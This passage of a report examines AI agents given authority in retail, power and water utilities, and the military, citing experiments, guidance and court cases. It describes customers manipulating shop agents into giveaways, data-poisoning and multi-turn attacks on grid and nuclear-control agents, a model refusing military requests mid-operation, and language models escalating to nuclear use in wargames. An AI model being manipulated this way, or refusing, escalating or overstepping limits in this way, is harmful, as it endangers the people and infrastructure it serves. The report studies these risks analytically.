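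Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, it had to check both with its research tools. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. The stock system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could now collect a customer's money before placing an order. These are ordinary shopkeeping practices, and a company could require them of an agent without waiting for a better model.

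In a less successful change, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required Claudius to get its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

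The joint guidance about agents recommends that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person approve it too when the stakes are high. This result suggests that a second agent's approval may add little if the agents share a model. A fixed rule against selling below cost would probably have protected the shop better than Seymour did.

The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Claudius could change prices by itself, but Anthropic gave it no means of paying for purchases, so a person checked each one. The second phase therefore offers little evidence about how an agent would handle a company's bank account.

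The agents also remained easy to mislead. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom, and the reporters persuaded the agent to give away products and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience. None of this took technical skill. The giveaways are a mild case of the confused deputy problem, because customers who had no authority to discount products persuaded an agent that did.

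### A larger shop with a credit card

In 2026, Andon Labs gave more authority to another agent, Luna, which also runs on a Claude model and manages a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna orders goods, sets prices and schedules human staff.

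*KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its AI. Luna, the AI agent, was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget. The budget fell by about $40,000, to $60,000, and the shop took in $20,000, so the budget covered about $60,000 of spending. Five months' rent was $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which would leave $2,500 for stock and the wages of two full-time workers. Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately. But many new shops lose money in their first months, and there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

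Luna was a lenient manager that gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals and was generous with days off. But Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers monitored its compliance. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, was pleased with how Luna treated staff, though he noted that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. An owner who judged agents by profit alone might therefore choose one that staff would like much less.

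Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs employs the workers itself and guarantees their wages, so their pay does not depend on Luna. The company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now". This is a sensible way to run such a test, because the owners can afford to lose the $100,000 but a worker may not be able to afford a missed wage.

### What regulators accept, and the problem of shared models

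Financial regulators accept automation in principle. In the Knight case, the SEC acknowledged that automated trading brings investors faster execution and some lower costs, but it faulted Knight for controls that had not kept pace with automation. The market access rule makes the broker that sends orders to the market responsible for these controls, so a broker whose AI agent sent bad orders could hardly excuse itself by blaming the agent.

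Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of British financial firms said they used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Of the uses reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. Gong expects AI agents to spread in the same way, with limited autonomy in increasingly important work, and argues that their economic value will come from widening the range of actions that firms can safely delegate. On this view, limits and approvals make an agent useful to a bank, because the bank could not let it act without them.

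Rules that apply to each firm separately may not prevent the harm caused when AI agents at many firms make the same mistake. Anthropic warned after the first phase of its shop experiment that errors could spread if many agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. In a stock market, agents at twenty brokers might misread the same company announcement and sell at the same moment, and the price could collapse even if each broker stayed within its own limit.

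## Electricity and water

In a power or water company, a command from a computer can open a switch on a high-voltage line, start a pump or change the amount of chlorine in a town's drinking water. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and controllers that run this equipment, to distinguish them from the information technology that handles email, bills and personnel files.

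Cancelling a wrong command does not always undo its effects. A waterworks can correct the chlorine dose quickly, but it cannot recover water that has already entered the mains. A grid operator can close a switch again, but by then other lines may have overloaded and shut down.

### From the pump to the billing office

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges the site's computers in levels from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies, including the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain and Germany. The table below applies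 the levels to a waterworks.

| Level | Example at a waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that sets the pump's speed | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens from which an operator runs the dosing process | Detecting early signs of faulty equipment |
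| 3: site-wide supervision | Records of every process on the site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, email | Agents and language models for office work, analysis of plant data, detection of cyber attacks |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, which learn from past measurements to estimate something specific, such as when a bearing will wear out. Language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied from the plant. The agencies' list combines established uses with potential ones, so it does not show how common each is.

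The levels describe where software runs, and software on the business network can still have a lot of authority. A language model that schedules maintenance could take the wrong pump out of service without connecting to any controller.

### Risks in the control room

The nine agencies accept that AI can save money, make plants more efficient and help operators make decisions. As an example of a suitable project, they describe a fictional company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The AI only needs to read data. If it predicts a failure wrongly, the company may replace parts too early, which wastes money but does little other harm. The AI could also miss a fault, but the company would be no worse off than before if it kept up its ordinary inspections.

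The agencies are more worried about other uses. A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it, which they call drift. For example, a waterworks might train a model on ten years of river readings to set the chlorine dose. If a drought then makes the river dirtier than in any of those years, the model may choose too small a dose.

False alarms are a problem even for a fairly accurate model, because real faults are rare. Suppose a water company checks 1,000 pumps, and one is about to fail. A model that catches every real fault but wrongly flags 2% of healthy pumps will produce about 20 false alarms and one real one. After inspecting 20 healthy pumps, an engineer may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

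Operators can also lose the skill to run a plant by hand if AI usually does it for them. They would need that skill most when the AI failed, much as Canada's government needed its experienced pay advisers after the Phoenix payroll system went wrong.

AI can also link processes that used to be separate, so that an error in one spreads to the next. A water company might use it to fill reservoirs only when electricity is cheap. A wrong price forecast, which would previously have raised the company's electricity bill, could then leave a town short of water. The agencies call this tighter coupling and say it increases the risk of cascading failure.

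The agencies' firmest warning is that language models, which can produce plausible but false answers, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They mean physical safety, so the warning does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance reports.

But a recommendation can amount to a safety decision if the operator has no time to check it. In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and three colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe a hypothetical AI assistant that advises a grid operator using manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. The researchers favour "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has limited permissions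 and connections, a person approves its actions, and there is a way to reverse them. But in their example, a person did approve the unsafe action. As with payments, an approver needs information that the attacker has not tampered with.

### The engineering reasons for the advice

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. A person can review decisions that can wait a few minutes, but cannot step in when a faulty line must be disconnected almost instantly, a job conventional relays already do. The agencies also warn that AI may be too slow for some control tasks.

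Where AI adjusts equipment continuously, one suggestion is to set thresholds at which a person has to step in. A waterworks might let AI change the chlorine dose by up to 5% and require approval for anything larger. It would also need to limit the total change, because ten 5% increases in a row would raise the dose by 63%.

The agencies also prefer that a plant push its data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. The waterworks would send copies of its readings to a separate computer, ideally over a one-way link. This network design enforces least privilege, because an attacker who took over the AI could read the data and give the operators bad advice but could not use the AI's connection to reach the pumps. The drawback is that someone has to carry out the AI's recommendations by another route, so a plant that follows this advice strictly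 cannot give the AI authority to execute.

The agencies also recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. A payroll office can usually switch off a faulty AI agent safely and finish the job the next day, but a town needs water all the time, so a waterworks must have something else ready to run the pumps. The agencies advise deciding in advance how poor the AI's results must be before the plant switches over. The plant should judge this with a separate sensor, since the AI may be acting on a false reading. The plant also has to maintain the old controller and have staff practise using it, which reduces the savings from AI.

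Some suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, so a utility may acquire it without asking for it. The agencies advise utilities to require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator turn it off. They also recommend testing AI outside the live plant before using it there, and logging its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell whether the AI, a person or an ordinary program took an action.

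### Google's cooling system

The best evidence for letting AI control physical equipment comes from Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

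The operators said that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could apply them itself. In August 2018, Google announced that AI was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. In this report's terms, the system had moved from authority to recommend to authority to execute.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how the controller works. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks, models that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits and sends it to the data centre.

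The AI system discards any action it rates as low-confidence and checks the rest against limits written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. The nine agencies recommended this kind of fallback seven years later.

Google's design departs from the agencies' advice in one respect, by sending commands into the site from an AI in the cloud. The agencies prefer that data only flow out. The local check reduces this risk, because an attacker who took over the AI could still only choose settings within the local limits.

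Gasparik and colleagues report that the energy saving, measured against performance before AI control, grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. They attribute the improvement to the system learning from more data. One operator was impressed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

The 30% saving is smaller than the 40% reported for the advisory system. The two figures are hard to compare because they may cover different data centres. Google had also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The published figures therefore don't show that direct control saved more energy than the advisory system did. Operators no longer had to apply each recommendation themselves, but the figures cover only cooling energy, not any staff time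 saved. They are also Google's own and more than eight years old.

### Why a language-model agent is different

Google's controller could choose among billions of combinations of settings, but only for cooling equipment, and engineers could compare each setting with a numerical limit. The controller also had a single measurable goal, so poor predictions would show up in the electricity meter readings.

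A language-model agent at a power company might read a work order, search a database, write a short program and email a contractor, all in one job. Engineers can set limits on some of these steps, but they cannot list every harmful email or program in advance.

An attacker could make Google's controller cool a room too little by giving it a false temperature reading, but could not use prompt injection to make it perform a different task.

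A utility could pair a narrow controller with a language model that explains what the controller is doing but has no control itself. Operators could then ask questions in plain English. A made-up answer could still mislead them, but it could not move a valve by itself.

### How a fault in Ohio became a blackout

Google's system sent commands every five minutes, but a power grid can fail much faster. When one transmission line shuts down, the power it was carrying moves at once to the others. Suppose three lines are carrying 60 megawatts each, and each can safely carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is still safe. If another fails, the last line has to carry all 180, and its protective equipment will disconnect it.

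Operators therefore have to prepare for the next failure while the power is still on. Under the 2003 North American rules, they had 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid able to survive another loss, for instance by changing generators' output or cutting off some customers.

On 14 August 2003, the operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, did not know that this half hour had begun because their alarm software had stalled shortly after 2.14 pm, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting accurate data. Nothing alerted the operators to the failure, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

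At 2.41 pm, the main server running the alarm software failed. The software moved automatically to a backup server while still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 3.08 pm and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room.

Meanwhile, at 3.05 pm, a high-voltage line had touched an overgrown tree and shut down, though it was carrying only 44% of its safe load. Another line hit a tree 26 minutes later, and a third at 3.41 pm. A neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy to report trouble on a line the two companies shared, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match what his own system showed.

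At about 4.06 pm, an overloaded line between the Sammis and Star substations shut down. After that, cutting off customers in Ohio could no longer stop the blackout from spreading. Protective relays made it spread faster. These relays disconnect a line when they detect high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit, but an overloaded grid can produce the same readings. Relays therefore disconnected lines that had no fault, and each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

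By 4.13 pm, more than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) blamed the blackout on the people and organisations that had failed to prevent the problems with the alarm software and a tree, rather than on the software or the tree itself. FirstEnergy had not kept its trees trimmed, had no backup monitoring tools and had not studied how vulnerable the area around Cleveland was.

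### Where AI could have helped

An AI agent with read access might have prevented the blackout. Data showing that lines had shut down was still arriving, so an agent could have noticed that three lines were out and no alarm had sounded, and connected this with the phone calls from other utilities. The operators had an hour between the first line failure and the point when the blackout became unavoidable, which was enough time to act on a warning.

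The case for giving an agent authority to act is weaker. During that hour, the most useful emergency action might have been to cut off some customers, and an agent that misread the data could black out part of a city for no reason. Once the blackout began to spread, a language model would probably have been too slow to help. FirstEnergy also lacked automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers when conditions cross a set threshold. This conventional system is simpler than an agent and easier to test.

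If operators came to rely on a monitoring agent and it stopped working without warning, they would be as badly off as FirstEnergy's operators were. A utility that uses such an agent needs a separate program to check that the agent is still running, and operators who still look at the grid themselves.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents on simulated grids. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) applies them to two standard calculations: finding a good way to run the generators within the grid's limits, and working out what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) explains that in such designs the language model usually passes the arithmetic to conventional software. This avoids many numerical errors, but the model may still run the wrong calculation or misunderstand the result.

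Some designs add a check before the agent acts. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which looks for places where the grid is outside its limits and proposes repairs that a second agent tries out on an isolated simulation. Repairs can't be tried out this way on a live grid, so a simulator is valuable as long as it closely matches the real grid.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) sets a harder test. An agent must find pairs of failures that would overload a standard model grid with 39 junctions, and it can check only a limited number of pairs. The test then uses hidden engineering calculations to check whether the agent's claims are correct, however convincing its report sounds. The limit on checks is realistic because a grid with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million possible pairs. Engineers would welcome an agent that could identify the pairs worth checking.

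The pilot test used a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage. The 2003 investigators listed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of voltage problems among the causes of the blackout, so an agent could do well on this test and still miss a dangerous voltage problem. The benchmark's developers suggest more realistic calculations and larger grids as later steps.

Other papers deal with more everyday utility work. The agent in *Grid-Mind* (2026) assesses whether a new project can connect to the grid at a given place and uses simulations to justify each approval or rejection. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) is about using AI agents to run the studies that high-voltage grid operators use to plan for equipment failures. An error in either kind of study could lead to a bad decision months later, but engineers would have time to find the error first.

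Tests with hostile users have been less encouraging. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* describes an experiment in which teams of language models operated a simulated nuclear control room. Attackers could make the teams lose critical safety functions by talking to them over several turns.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* also points out that earlier researchers had not tampered with the data that both an agent and its safety check rely on. Suppose a false reading shows a power line at 60% of its capacity when it is really at 110%. The agent proposes sending more power through the line, and the simulator approves because it uses the same false reading, so their agreement is not evidence of safety. An independent sensor on the line would be a better check than a second AI model.

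*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on AI agents in power systems and three other engineering fields. It reports a mismatch between what benchmarks measure and what real operations require, and finds no adequate safety guarantees for deliberate attacks or for conditions that differ from an agent's training. The lack of guarantees for unfamiliar conditions is a serious problem for power grids, because their worst failures tend to happen in unusual conditions.

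### What grid operators are doing

Some grid organisations have moved beyond simulation. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that, at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, the California grid operator and two research organisations joined a panel on their field experience with generative and agentic AI. OATI organised the panel and supplies software to the industry, so it has an interest in presenting AI as ready for use. It describes the danger as "a single wrong recommendation" that could lead to an outage, which suggests that the AI mainly advises people.

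ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is positive about AI in general. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes these techniques as proven able to improve real-time decisions and reduce risks to reliability. But the paper covers many kinds of machine learning, so it is not an endorsement of agents that operate switches.

NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, which acknowledges that the grid is becoming more complex, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC's security rules already affect which models a control room can use. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, says the rules currently allow no cloud service. The laboratory therefore wants a model that runs on a utility's own computers, or even on a laptop. Such a model would probably be smaller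 than the leading commercial ones, so it may not match their test results.

In the long run, the same laboratory hopes for more than support for people's decisions. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* also mentions "predictive online control", which would mean authority to execute. The simulated tests so far do not come close to justifying that authority.

Utilities may also have to deal with agents they did not choose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical grid in which many AI agents trade electricity and start to copy one another. Something similar could happen with home batteries. If agents in 100,000 homes responded to the same low price by each charging a battery at 5 kilowatts, demand would jump by 500 megawatts, nearly the output of a large generating unit. Each household would have authorised its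 agent to charge one battery, but the grid operator would have had no say.

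## Defence

Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from writing software to suggesting bombing targets. The five countries' cyber agencies report that AI agents already operate in defence, but governments publish far less about these agents than Utah has published about its prescription pilot. The best public evidence comes from the United States, which has a written policy on autonomous weapons and, since March 2026, a court fight over who may limit the military's use of AI. The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and recent documents use both names.

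### From paperwork to weapons

In administration and logistics, a mistake usually wastes time and money, and someone can often reverse it. Much of the AI in these areas prepares work for a person to approve. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 allows the Pentagon's developers to write software with AI but requires them to treat the code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security.

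Project Spectrum Strike, an administrative tool, may have authority to act without human confirmation. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes it as AI software that automates the coordination and approval of federal radio frequencies, but does not specify whether a person confirms each approval. If the software gave a drone detector the same frequency as a nearby radio, an operator could reassign one of them within minutes, but the detector might miss a drone before then.

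In intelligence analysis, AI mainly reads and recommends. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls Project Maven the Defense Department's most prominent AI tool. Maven analyses images and video from drones and can identify potential targets by itself. If it labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, an analyst can look at the picture and correct the label. If it misses a real launcher, the error is harder to catch, because the analyst may never open that picture. The department does not appear to publish the rate of either error.

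The Pentagon also uses AI to help choose targets. In June 2026 it announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. The agents are meant only to recommend targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

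A person can approve every strike and still have little influence on what the military hits. Suppose six officers split 300 suggested targets over a 12-hour shift. Each has about 14 minutes per target, enough to look at recent images and ask who lives nearby. If AI raises the number of suggestions to 3,000, each has less than a minute and a half. In both cases, the Pentagon could truthfully claim that a human made every decision. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who come to rely on an agent's advice may follow it with little thought, which in effect leaves the agent in charge. How long the Pentagon's reviewers spend on each target is not public.

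The US military expects to delegate more to AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at, but did not publish the revision. The latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters who read the revised doctrine found a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice, in which humans initiate actions, and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An agent in such a system would have authority to act unless a person stopped it in time. The chapter is a forecast and does not itself give any system that authority.

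A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is right, the Pentagon has not yet given AI the authority to release weapons, but outsiders cannot check this because the details of many weapons are secret. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This shows that cheap drones are effective, but not that autonomous ones are, since a pilot can fly a drone remotely.

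### What US policy requires of a weapon

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban them.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as some homing missiles do after launch (DefenseScoop, 2023). Both kinds must undergo rigorous hardware and software testing. The Department of War adds in its summary that a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and that its users must take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

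The requirement concerns how engineers design the weapon and does not require anyone to approve each shot. A ship's captain who switches on an anti-missile gun for an hour has used judgment about when and where to allow force, even if the gun then picks its own targets. An officer who approves every shot has used more judgment. The word "appropriate" in the directive could cover either case, depending on the circumstances.

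Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision missed a chance to clear up this kind of ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase had been a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been very significant. There is a practical case for flexible wording, because a rule strict enough for a bomber could make an anti-missile gun useless, but the flexibility also makes violations hard to prove.

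The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also a problem. If an AI program suggests a target and an officer accepts it after ten seconds, an operator has still selected the target, so a missile that then hits it would seem to count as semi-autonomous, however little the officer knew. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls this a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons.

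The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore would not cover an agent that shut down an enemy's power station over a computer network or, apparently, a program that only recommends targets. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the police or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in US drone strikes abroad.

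The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may already be changing. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive.

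Rivera and colleagues cite a stricter proposal for nuclear weapons, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 that would require human oversight of US nuclear decisions. Even a rule that only a person may order a launch would leave AI some influence over the order. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond would be deciding on false information.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

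Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

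After the talks failed, Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from another supplier, but the label also let it stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a supplier's limits could make its AI unusable when a commander needs it in the middle of an operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The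 Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a government that uses force badly but have no such control over a software company.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, after an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials supported the company, writing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a label like Anthropic's. A supplier may also know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, which is a reason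 to take the limits it sets seriously even if the supplier should not have the final word.

The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, so Anthropic's condition on weapons would not have forbidden anything the Pentagon admits to doing. But the Pentagon's wording, "all lawful purposes", could include autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The April doctrine also raises the possibility that the armed forces will need "completely autonomous systems". By agreeing to that wording, Anthropic would have accepted future uses that nobody had yet described. Its own condition would have required the Pentagon to get a company's consent to change how it fights.

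Excluding Anthropic only partly addresses the fear of refusals. Even after lawyers have settled the meaning of a contract, any language model might decline a request during an operation, because its training affects which requests it will answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals in the court record. An armed force that depends on a model from any supplier needs to test it on realistic requests and keep another way of doing the job.

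Courts have reached opposite results because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California rejected the label under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing that label.

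On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label. The law behind the label covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require proof of hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the label. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

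On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the second law.

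In both rulings, the judges considered only whether particular laws allowed the Pentagon to punish or exclude a supplier that refused its terms. They did not settle whether a supplier or the state should set the limits on military AI. Congress could answer that question by writing limits on autonomous weapons into law. This would make the meaning of "all lawful purposes" clearer and give companies less reason to write their own limits into contracts.

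### The argument from speed

Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for approval. Suppose a ship's radar detects 30 missiles 60 kilometres away, travelling at a kilometre a second. They will arrive in one minute. If the crew needs 20 seconds to assess each missile and approve a shot, it can deal with only three. The ship's best chance is a system that fires by itself while a person supervises and can switch it off.

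Military leaders apply the same reasoning more widely. The April doctrine argues that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require autonomous systems. Hegseth complained in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". In a memo about defences against drones, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo speeds up approvals to supply the equipment and does not change the rules for using it, but its point about delay is sound, because drones can kill soldiers who are still waiting for their defences to be approved.

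But the crew has the same minute to notice that the system is wrong. Suppose a friendly aircraft is returning to the ship with a broken identification signal, and the software classifies it as a missile because of its speed and angle of descent. The crew sees that label on the screen, and to overrule it they need information from another source, such as a radio call to the pilot, which they may not get in time. If they trust the system, they will probably let it fire. Always stopping to check would save the aircraft but may lose the ship to a real missile.

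Protective relays made a similar mistake in the 2003 blackout, but engineers could reconnect the power lines. Nobody can bring back an aircrew.

A commander therefore has to use most of her judgment before the attack. She can turn on automatic firing only when an attack is likely, keep friendly aircraft out of one part of the sky, and limit the system to objects moving faster than any of those aircraft. Each precaution has a drawback. The speed limit, for example, would let a slow missile through. But she can weigh these drawbacks over hours, with advice from pilots and engineers. The off switch is still useful against a repeated error, because a supervisor who sees one bad shot can turn the system off before it fires another.

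The argument from speed is much weaker for targets that cannot move. A building will usually still be there after an hour of checking, so a faster system helps less, and a wrong choice does just as much harm. Weeks before the new doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Bloomberg's report does not attribute the strike to AI. For a missile launcher that drives away after firing, there may be only a few minutes, which might be enough for a person to check one target properly but not twenty.

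People also make fatal mistakes. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which opens with his own Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A supporter of automation could fairly reply that software does not get tired. To choose between people and machines for a given task, an armed force would have to compare how often each makes the wrong choice under the same conditions. No such comparison for current weapons appears to be public.

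### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested language models in wargames, where mistakes harm nobody. Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations and had copies of the same model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that the world was simulated.

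The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to avoid harm. All five showed some escalation, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results. The models are now more than three years old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

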